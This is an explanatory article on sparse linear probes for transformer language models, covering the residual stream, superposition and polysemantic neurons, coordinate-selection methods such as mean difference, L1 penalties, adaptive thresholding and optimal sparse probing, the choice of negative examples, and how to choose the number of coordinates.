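# Sparse linear probes: recovering a feature from a few coordinates of a model's representation

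## Probes, coordinates and directions

A sparse linear probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict a labelled property of a neural network's input. It uses a weighted sum of a few of the numbers the network computes from that input. Researchers use these probes to find where a network represents a property and to estimate how many of those numbers represent it.

A language model receives the phrase "social security" as two tokens (words or pieces of words). Together they mean something that neither means alone, so the model has to combine them at the second token to predict well what comes next. If it does, the combined meaning could be carried by one of the thousands of numbers the model computes at that token, by a handful of them, or by nearly all of them. How many carry it depends partly on which set of numbers one examines.

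### The residual stream and its blocks

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the token's existing one, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a block adds unless a later block removes it. Some authors call this vector the "embedding", so "residual dimension" and "embedding dimension" both mean one of its *d* entries. Small models have hundreds of these entries, and large ones can have tens of thousands.

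Attention blocks move information from one token to another. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the matrix $W_V$ picks out what the head takes from it, and $W_O$ maps the result back to *d* numbers. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much each earlier token contributes; the head obtains them by comparing the streams at *i* and *j* through two more matrices. In the running example, a head that attends to the preceding token can add to the stream at "security" the information that the word before was "social".

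The MLP block works on one token at a time. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the paper that introduced sparse probing with a strict limit on coordinates to transformer language models of several sizes, write its update as follows, leaving attention aside:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

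Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream for token *t* after layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ is a normalisation that rescales the vector. Each row of the matrix $W_{fc}$ corresponds to one neuron and produces a weighted sum of the stream's entries. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The vector $b_{fc}$ adds a constant to each sum, and the function $\sigma$ then acts on each sum separately. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues study, $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps the results back to *d* numbers, $b_{\text{proj}}$ adds another constant vector, and the block adds the total to the stream.

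A single neuron can detect "social security". Its row of $W_{fc}$ gives positive weight to "the previous token was *social*" and "this token is *security*", and a negative constant keeps the sum below zero unless both are true.

Many authors use "neuron" for any entry of any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues reserve it for the numbers immediately after $\sigma$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do the same in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and call the entries of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". The term "coordinate" covers both neurons in this narrower sense and the entries of other vectors.

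### Linear probes and k-sparse probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs text through the model, records an activation vector *x* for each of many tokens, and labels each token for the property in question. A linear probe then computes

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

where *w* holds one weight for each coordinate, *b* is a constant and *z* is the readout. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that the readouts match the labels as closely as possible. For a yes-or-no property the probe predicts "yes" when *z* is above zero; for a quantity, *z* is the estimate itself. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe in which at most *k* of the weights differ from zero. With *k* = 1 it reads a single coordinate, and with no limit it is an ordinary dense probe.

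The property that a probe predicts is a feature if the activations represent it, though researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, prefer to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which allows for features that people have no name for. Probing requires labels, so in practice it works with properties that people recognise, and these may not match how the network divides up its inputs.

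The architecture gives a reason to use a *linear* probe. Each MLP neuron's pre-activation is a row of weights times the normalised residual stream, plus a constant, which is the same form as the probe. So if a linear probe on the residual stream can recover a feature, a neuron in the next MLP block could in principle pick it up in one step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such features linearly accessible, and they give this as one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. In this representation, each feature *i* has a vector $W_i$, and an activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

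### A rotation changes the number of coordinates

A direction need not run along an axis. Suppose that a layer has only two coordinates and represents two features, *f* and *g*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the first coordinate equals *f* and the second equals *g*, a 1-sparse probe with weights (1, 0) reads *f* perfectly. Now rotate the activations by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

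$$y_1 = \frac{f-g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{f+g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and they take these values:

| *f* | *g* | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

Neither coordinate alone is enough to recover *f*. The coordinate *y*₁ is zero both when the two features are absent and when they are both present, and *y*₂ is 0.71 whichever feature occurs alone. A probe with weights (1/√2, 1/√2) recovers *f* exactly, as the last column shows. The rotation therefore loses no information, but it increases the number of coordinates required to recover *f* from one to two.

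The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel *g*. If *g* never occurred in the dataset, either coordinate would work alone, and a researcher would conclude that one was enough. The number of coordinates a probe needs therefore depends on the feature, the coordinate system and the examples. The choice of coordinate system does not matter for a dense probe, because rotating the weights along with the activations leaves every readout unchanged.

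### Why neurons and residual dimensions differ

Searching for a few meaningful coordinates makes sense only if something in the network favours one coordinate system over its rotations. Researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis.

Ferrando and colleagues use a small network to explain why individual coordinates might mean something. If a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then directly by another, one can insert a rotation after the first matrix and undo it inside the second. The output stays the same for every input, but the numbers in between change, so there is no reason for any one of them to mean something. An elementwise nonlinearity between the two matrices prevents this. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which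 ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so rotating the neurons changes what the network computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards.

This also creates some pressure during training to line features up with neurons, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other when they pass through it. Features still don't always line up with neurons, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that a privileged basis makes alignment more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

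The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. Blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to compensate without changing the model's behaviour. Normalisation complicates this slightly because it has a learned scale factor for each coordinate. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these factors among the parts that tie a model to particular axes, although Ferrando and colleagues note that one can fold them into the matrix that follows.

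If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, sparse probes on it would find little. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature would then contribute only about 1/√*d* of its magnitude to each coordinate. With 4,096 dimensions that is one sixty-fourth, so ten typical coordinates would together account for about a quarter of one percent of the direction's squared length. Trained models depart from this theoretical expectation to some degree. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) places their axes between a random rotation and the best possible alignment.

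### Distributed features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Researchers often confuse three ideas here, and Gurnee and colleagues separate them by what one has to examine to establish each.

A *distributed feature* is one whose direction combines several coordinates. Researchers can establish that a feature is distributed by studying it alone. The combination may involve a few neurons, say two to five, or a tenth of the layer, or all of it. "Social security" involves only a few, since Gurnee and colleagues could separate it from other phrases by adding up the activations of three neurons.

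A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity is an observation about a single neuron, and the discussion post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes it from any explanation of why it happens.

One such explanation is *superposition*, in which a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each readout picks up some contribution from other features, which is called interference. Demonstrating superposition conclusively requires counting more features than the layer has coordinates.

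A small example shows how a network can tolerate this. Three features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. A readout along the first direction gives 1 when the first feature is present alone, −0.5 when either of the others is present alone, and 0.5 when the first and second occur together. A threshold at 0.25 sorts all of these cases correctly. But when all three features occur at once, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore suits rare features, which seldom coincide. It also causes less interference in high-dimensional spaces. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

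Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish superposition in the residual stream from superposition among MLP neurons. The residual stream stores features that earlier blocks have already computed, in compressed form, for later blocks to use. It has a lot to store. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues estimate that, in the middle of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Among MLP neurons, the network has to compute more features than it has neurons, and the nonlinearity makes the interference harder to analyse.

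Superposition among neurons means that some of them must be polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotated example above, both coordinates respond to both features and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. Rotating the representation back would give each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions, so some researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activations as a much longer vector with few active entries.

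Superposition can also occur without distributed features. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Each feature is represented by only one neuron, and the model can use the kind of text it is processing to distinguish between that neuron's two features.

A property may also need several coordinates because the network represents it as a combination of simpler features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition: a network may represent a green square with one neuron for green and another for square. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a network might well represent through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A 1-sparse probe for the whole description would then do badly and a 3-sparse probe well. The same would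 happen if three polysemantic neurons held the description in superposition, so the probes' scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### What the limit on coordinates is for

The most direct benefit of a sparse probe is that it helps locate information within a layer. A dense probe can establish that the layer contains the information, but it usually gives some weight to every coordinate. A probe with three non-zero weights narrows the search to three coordinates. A researcher can then examine what else activates them, or switch them off and see what the model can no longer do.

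Limiting the number of coordinates also weakens the probe, which is useful because a powerful probe may fit the labels even when the model hasn't computed the feature. With 4,096 coordinates, a dense linear probe can fit any labels on 4,097 activation vectors, unless the vectors all lie in one hyperplane. A probe with three weights can memorise far less, so its success is better evidence that the model itself has computed the feature.

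A sparse probe's success is better evidence that the model has computed a feature, but it isn't proof, because the probe may be combining the coordinates itself. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if the previous token was "social" and another is 1 if the current token is "security", each is 0 otherwise, and the model has not yet combined them. A probe with *k* = 2 that adds the two coordinates and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive readout only for the full phrase. A 1-sparse probe could not do this with either coordinate alone.

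Olah describes a similar case in which a network has a separate neuron for every pairing of shape and colour. A linear probe would detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but he thinks it would be wrong to say the network has a "red" feature. A probe limited to one coordinate could find the red circles but would miss the red squares.

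## Fitting a probe that may use only k coordinates

To fit a k-sparse probe, a researcher has to choose which coordinates it uses and what weight each one gets. Suppose that *k* is already fixed, and that each example *i* has an activation vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, equal to 1 if the example has the property and −1 if it doesn't. The best probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

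Each term of the sum is the logistic loss on one example. It is close to zero when the readout has the same sign as the label and a large magnitude, and it grows roughly in proportion to that magnitude when the sign is wrong. $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. If the feature is a quantity instead of a binary label, a researcher can replace the logistic loss with squared error and keep the constraint.

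Once the coordinates are fixed, the rest is ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves quickly. Choosing the coordinates is harder because there are so many possible subsets. Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The largest one they used has 16,384 neurons in each layer, and the number of ways to choose eight of them is

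$$\binom{16384}{8}\approx 1.3\times 10^{29}$$

A computer that fitted a million probes per second would need about four million billion years to try all these subsets. The problem is also NP-hard (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, *Sparse Classification*, 2017), so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Researchers instead use either a quick rule that tends to pick good coordinates or an exact search that can rule out most subsets without fitting a probe to each.

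### Scoring each coordinate separately

The quickest rules give every coordinate a score, keep the *k* highest and fit a probe to those. The simplest score is the mean difference. For coordinate *j* it is

$$m_j=\bar{x}_j^{+}-\bar{x}_j^{-}$$

where $\bar{x}_j^{+}$ is the coordinate's average over the positive examples and $\bar{x}_j^{-}$ is its average over the negative ones. Researchers usually rank by the absolute value of $m_j$, so that a coordinate that drops when the property is present counts as much as one that rises.

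The mean difference ignores how much a coordinate varies within each class. Two coordinates may both average 1 higher on positive examples, but if the values within each class have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one and 5 in the other, the first is far more useful. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the variance between the classes with the variance within them. For two classes it equals

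$$F_j=\frac{m_j^2}{v_j\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance within the classes, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. In this example the first coordinate's F-statistic is 100 times the second's.

A third score is mutual information, which measures how much a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect relationships that the other two scores miss. For example, a coordinate might be 0 on every positive example and either −1 or 1, equally often, on the negative ones. Its mean difference is zero, although its value determines the label. But a linear probe can't fully use such a coordinate, because it applies a single threshold and the negative examples lie on both sides of the positive ones.

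### Standardising the coordinates

Multiplying a coordinate by ten does not change what an unpenalised probe can predict from it, since the probe can use a tenth of the weight, but it makes the coordinate's mean difference ten times larger. To keep scale from affecting selection, researchers often standardise each coordinate first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Bertsimas and colleagues do this in their tests on synthetic data. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead divides each coordinate by its average non-zero value, which makes sense for coordinates that are zero on most inputs.

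The F-statistic doesn't depend on the scale of a coordinate. Once the coordinates are standardised, ranking by absolute mean difference gives the same order as ranking by F, because both orders then depend only on the ratio of the mean difference to the spread within the classes.

The averages, standard deviations and scores should come from the training examples alone. Suppose that all 16,384 coordinates in a layer are pure noise and a researcher has 100 labelled examples. The best of those coordinates will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the labels by chance. If the researcher chose it using the test examples as well, its test score would make it look informative even though it is noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by repeating both the standardisation and the selection within each training fold of its five-fold cross-validation.

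### Ranking by the weights of a larger probe

Scoring coordinates separately can select several that carry the same information. If the eight highest-scoring neurons all respond to the same thing, a probe that uses all eight may do little better than a probe that uses one. Alternatively, one can train a probe on every coordinate at once and rank them by the size of their weights.

The usual way to restrict a probe to a few coordinates is to add an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, to the training loss. The penalty pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ. A penalty on the squared weights lacks this effect, because its push weakens as a weight shrinks. Standardising the coordinates matters here too, because a coordinate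 with small values needs a larger weight to have the same influence, and so incurs a larger penalty.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. In the simplest case, with squared error and uncorrelated coordinates on a common scale, it moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the weights without a penalty are 3, 1 and 0.2 and the amount is 0.5, the penalised weights are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. This removes the third coordinate but also changes the ratio of the first two weights from 3:1 to 5:1. Refitting the probe to the two remaining coordinates without the L1 penalty restores the weights 3 and 1. The penalised probe is therefore useful for choosing the coordinates, but the final weights should come from the refitted probe.

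Gurnee and colleagues train a new logistic regression on the selected neurons, whichever method chose them. This makes the selection methods easier to compare. Researchers had often used the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

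L1 selection, also known as the Lasso, is still in use. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares neurons chosen this way with random ones, and reports that the chosen neurons are spread over many layers but concentrated in the last. The L1 penalty tends to keep too many coordinates. When Bertsimas and colleagues used it to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer using the activity of 14,858 genes, it selected 171 genes, while their exact method selected 50 and predicted almost as well. This matters less when *k* is fixed and the researcher keeps only the *k* largest weights. When Bertsimas and colleagues gave both methods the true number of relevant coordinates in synthetic data, both found the right ones given enough examples, although the exact method needed somewhat fewer.

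### Adaptive thresholding

A single ranking doesn't reflect how the weights would change once other coordinates are removed. Gurnee and colleagues propose adaptive thresholding, which removes coordinates in stages. The researcher first fits a probe to a large set of coordinates with L1 and L2 penalties. They then keep the coordinates with the largest absolute weights, fit a new probe to those alone, and repeat until they reach the smallest *k* of interest.

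Refitting can change which coordinates seem important. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the first probe may split the weight between them, so each looks less important than it is. Once one neuron is removed, the next probe can give the other the full weight. Adaptive thresholding never restores a coordinate it has removed, so it may still miss the best subset. Some work on earlier language models instead added coordinates one at a time, using a probe that models each class as a Gaussian distribution.

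The main advantage of adaptive thresholding is that one run produces a probe for every *k* on the schedule. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons down to one, which gave them a curve of performance against *k* for each feature.

### Optimal sparse probing

An exact search has to prove that no other subset of *k* coordinates gives a lower loss. Bertsimas and colleagues do this without fitting a probe on every subset. They describe a subset by a vector *s* of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each coordinate the probe may use. They define *c*(*s*) as the lowest loss a probe can achieve with those coordinates, including a small penalty on the squared weights.

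The function *c* is convex if one allows the entries of *s* to take any value between 0 and 1. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so for any other subset *t*,

$$c(t)\ \ge\ c(s)+\nabla c(s)\cdot(t-s)$$

The left-hand side is the loss from fitting a probe to *t*. Computing the right-hand side requires only the fit to *s*, so one fit gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. If the best loss so far is 100 and the bound for some subset is 120, there is no need to fit a probe to that subset.

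The gradient also indicates where to look next. Its entry for coordinate *j* is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\sum_i\alpha_i x_{ij}\right)^{2}$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on the squared weights, and $\alpha_i$ is largest in size for the examples that the current probe fits worst. The entry is strongly negative when coordinate *j* lines up with the current probe's errors. Subsets that include such a coordinate get low bounds, so the search tries them sooner.

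Each bound rules out part of the search space, so this is called a cutting-plane method. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting subset. Bertsimas and colleagues take theirs from an L1-penalised probe.
2. Fit a probe to the subset, record its loss and add the resulting bound to the list.
3. Use an integer-programming solver to find the subset whose loss could be lowest, given all the bounds so far.
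4. If that lowest possible loss is no better than the best loss already achieved, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new subset.

When the algorithm stops at step 4, it has found a subset and proved that no other is better. In tests by Bertsimas and colleagues, it usually found the best subset quickly and spent much of the remaining time on the proof. More data made the proof easier. With few examples, the search required thousands of bounds and hit a three-minute limit, while with many it needed fewer than twenty and finished in seconds.

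Gurnee and colleagues call their version optimal sparse probing. They replace the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yz*), which is zero when the readout *z* has the right sign and a size of at least 1. After the search, they refit the probe on the chosen neurons with logistic regression, as they do for the other methods.

### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods, apart from adaptive thresholding, on more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, programming languages, two-word phrases and the occupations of people mentioned in the text. They probed MLP neurons and measured performance on held-out examples with the F1 score:

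$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of positive examples that the probe detects. The scores are averages, taken after choosing the best layer for each combination of model and feature. Times are in seconds.

| How the neurons were chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Time |
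|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The five selection methods differ by at most 0.02 at any *k*. Mean difference performs as well as any of them for a single neuron and is about 180 times faster than optimal sparse probing. The L1-penalised probe and the optimal method gain more from extra neurons, probably because both evaluate neurons jointly and can avoid near-duplicates.

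The optimal method isn't always the best, partly because its guarantee covers the training loss rather than the F1 score on new examples. The guarantee also holds only for one particular penalty on the squared weights, which Gurnee and colleagues note often had to be quite strong for the search to finish in reasonable time. They limited searches to 60 seconds, and searches at larger values of *k* often reached that limit. They also let the optimal method choose from only the 50 neurons with the greatest mean difference, which still have 537 million subsets of eight, while the other methods could choose from the top 1,024.

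Eight random neurons reach an average F1 score of 0.755, which is higher than one might expect. Some of this is due to the metric, because a probe that always predicts "yes" scores 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.33 when a fifth are. In the datasets compared, the share of positive examples ranges from about a tenth to a half. Gurnee and colleagues say they filtered the neurons by mean difference before all their experiments, so the "random" neurons may also have come from the top 1,024, which is the top sixteenth of a layer in the largest model.

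But the activations contain a lot of redundant information, so the advantage of selecting coordinates shrinks as *k* grows. Selecting by mean difference beats random choice by 0.26 at *k* = 1 and by 0.14 at *k* = 8. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is a factual hallucination. Selected neurons had their clearest advantage over random ones from the same layers when the probe could use very few neurons, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. A high score from a probe with hundreds of coordinates is therefore weak evidence that those particular coordinates matter.

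Which method works best also depends on the data. In the Pythia comparison, mean difference does better than L1 ranking at *k* = 1 and 2 but worse from *k* = 3 onwards. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made some of these properties correlate. L1 ranking worked better at low *k*, and mean difference generally overtook it between *k* = 5 and *k* = 10. One possible reason is that a coordinate for a correlated property also has a large mean difference, so a score that treats coordinates separately can rank it too high.

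Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for covering a wide range of *k*, and optimal sparse probing when a researcher needs a guarantee. They also suggest finding promising neurons and layers with a fast method, then checking and improving the choice with the optimal method.

### A coordinate that helps only in combination

All of the methods in the comparison began with a filter based on mean difference. A small example illustrates what such a filter can miss. Let *z* be the feature, equal to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let *u* be an unrelated quantity that is −2, 0 or 2 with equal chance. The layer has two coordinates:

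$$x_1=z+u,\qquad x_2=u$$

The possible values of $x_1$ are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely, and the corresponding values of *z* are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the two classes alternate, no threshold on $x_1$ classifies more than four of the six cases correctly, so the best 1-sparse probe is right 67% of the time. But $x_1-x_2$ equals *z* in every case, so the best 2-sparse probe is always right.

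Selecting coordinates by mean difference would never produce this probe. The average of $x_2$ is zero whether *z* is 0 or 1, so its score is zero. Its F-statistic and its mutual information with the label are also zero, because $x_2$ has the same distribution in both classes. In a real sample the scores would not be exactly zero, but they would be no larger than those of an irrelevant coordinate. Ranking coordinates by any of these scores would therefore leave out $x_2$, and using the scores as a filter would remove it before a better method was applied. An L1-penalised probe trained on both coordinates would keep $x_2$, because a negative weight on it cancels *u*.

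Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that may depend on blood pressure but not on age. If blood pressure normally varies with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, even though age alone would not help. The same situation could arise in a neural network when one coordinate mixes the feature with another signal and a second coordinate carries only that other signal.

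The comparison on Pythia can't show how often this happens, because the filter had already removed any such neurons. The filter may also have made the methods look more alike than they are. A researcher could test for this by training an L1-penalised probe on the unfiltered layer and checking whether it selects coordinates with a mean difference near zero.

Suppressors also affect how to interpret a successful probe. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a similar pair of coordinates and show that the best possible linear classifier generally gives the suppressor a non-zero weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) makes the same point with $x_1-x_2$, where only $x_1$ contains the signal but the weights are equal in size, which wrongly suggests that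 the coordinates are equally important. Wilming and colleagues examine one remedy, which is to compute the covariance between each coordinate and the fitted probe's output. In the example above, this covariance is 0.25 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$, which correctly identifies $x_1$ as the only coordinate that represents the feature, even though the probe needs both to recover it.

### Choosing the negative examples

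Every selection method looks for coordinates that separate the positive examples from the negative ones in the dataset, so the negative examples largely determine what it finds. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, which respond to different kinds of text:

| Neuron responds to | Politicians' names | Other people's names | Other political text | Unrelated text |
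|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | yes | no | no | no |
| Political content | yes | no | yes | no |
| People | yes | yes | no | no |

If the dataset contains only people's names, with politicians as positives and everyone else as negatives, a neuron for politicians and a neuron for politics in general both separate the classes perfectly. The probe might therefore select the second, which also responds to "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, very few of them will be names, so a neuron for people will do almost as well as the neuron for politicians. Distinguishing all three neurons requires negatives that include both other people's names and political text that doesn't name a politician.

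Gurnee and colleagues built several of their datasets with this in mind. For the phrase "social security", the negatives are "social" followed by a different word and "security" preceded by a different word, so a neuron that detects only one of the words will fail. For verb tense, all the negatives are verbs. For the numerators of LaTeX fractions, half the negatives are denominators and half are random tokens. In the datasets about people, they used only the activations at the surname, since a first name often reveals a person's gender.

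Some properties, such as the language of a text, belong to a whole passage. For these, Gurnee and colleagues often average each neuron's activation over the passage and train the probe on the averages. They then don't need to know which tokens activate the neuron, but the result is less specific. A neuron that responds only to French nouns will have a higher average on French text than on other text, so it may look like a neuron for French in general.

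Rare features create a further problem, because the proportion of positive examples is usually much higher in a probing dataset than in ordinary text. Suppose that a neuron activates on every occurrence of a feature and on 1% of all other tokens. If a fifth of the examples in the dataset are positive, about 96% of the neuron's activations come from the feature. If the feature occurs at one token in 10,000 in ordinary text, only about 1% of the neuron's activations there come from it.

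Gurnee and colleagues encountered this with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95 when the negatives were random tokens from outside these titles. But in full documents, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The random negatives had included too few section titles to affect the score.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a more extreme case when they probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, so a randomly chosen positive example got a higher readout than a randomly chosen negative one 98.8% of the time. But when they searched a large collection of web text for the passage that activated each neuron most strongly, almost none of those passages contained the phrase the neuron had been selected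 for.

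## Choosing how many coordinates to allow

The right value of *k* depends on what the researcher wants from the probe. Someone building a detector wants the best predictions on new text, so any coordinate that improves them is worth including. But if the goal is to study how a network represents a feature, the researcher wants the smallest set of coordinates that carries it, and every irrelevant coordinate is a mistake. Wu and Wang (2019), in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*, draw the same distinction between tuning a model for prediction and tuning it for "support recovery", identifying the variables that really belong in the model.

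### Why a penalty tuned for prediction keeps too many coordinates

In an L1-penalised probe, the penalty strength λ determines how many coordinates remain. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the examples into five or ten parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. They then choose the λ with the lowest average error.

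This procedure aims for good prediction and tends to keep too many coordinates. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) proved this for a simple case in which the target is correlated with only one of many independent variables. As the numbers of examples and variables grow, the probability that the best λ for prediction selects the wrong set approaches 1. The selected set contains many variables unrelated to the target.

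The penalty strength λ controls both which coordinates remain and how much their weights shrink. Suppose one coordinate strongly predicts the target, 10,000 others are noise, and all are uncorrelated and on the same scale. A stronger penalty removes more of the noise coordinates, but it also shrinks the useful weight, which makes the predictions worse.

Squared prediction error is lowest when the penalty moves each weight towards zero by about 3.2 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a weight. About 0.12% of the noise weights are larger than that by chance, so around 12 noise coordinates remain alongside the useful one. To have a 95% chance of removing all the noise coordinates, the penalty would have to move each weight by about 4.6 standard errors, which would double the squared error from shrinking the useful weight.

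Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that, under certain assumptions, an L1 penalty stronger than the one that is best for prediction can recover the right set of coordinates. Refitting the probe on the selected coordinates without the penalty also helps, because the researcher can compare values of *k* without shrinkage affecting the result.

### The one-standard-error rule

Even without shrinkage, the value of *k* with the lowest held-out error may be larger than necessary. Beyond some point the error often barely changes with *k*, so chance determines where it is lowest. Under the one-standard-error rule, the researcher therefore chooses the smallest *k* whose average error is within one standard error of the minimum. The standard error is estimated by dividing the standard deviation of the errors across the parts by the square root of the number of parts.

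Suppose the lowest average loss is 0.204, at *k* = 64, with a standard error of 0.010. If the loss is 0.212 at *k* = 8 and 0.230 at *k* = 4, the rule selects 8. Researchers often use the rule to choose λ, but mlr-org's *mlr3fselect.one_se_rule*, from an R package, applies it directly to the number of variables.

*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule on simulated and real data. The rule was usually better than minimising the error at identifying the right variables when only a few mattered, but it often gave worse predictions. On a dataset of Boston house prices with 13 candidate variables, it kept 8 on average, while minimising the error kept 11. The rule made practically no difference to variable selection in simulations where every pair of variables was equally correlated.

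The estimated standard error could also be off by 50 to 100% in either direction, partly because the training sets overlap, so the errors on different parts are not independent. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) describes the rule as a heuristic and warns against treating it as a statement of confidence in the selected variables.

The rule also depends on the size of the dataset. With four times as many examples, the standard error is roughly half as large, so the rule may select a larger *k* even though the network hasn't changed.

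### Sweeping over k

A researcher can fit probes for many values of *k* instead of choosing one, then plot their performance on held-out examples. If the curve is already high at *k* = 1, a single coordinate tracks the feature well. If it starts low and levels off at *k* = 4, the probe needs a few coordinates, either because the feature is in superposition or because it combines simpler features. If it is still rising at *k* = 256, the representation may be dense, or the probe may be combining many coordinates that are each only weakly related to the feature.

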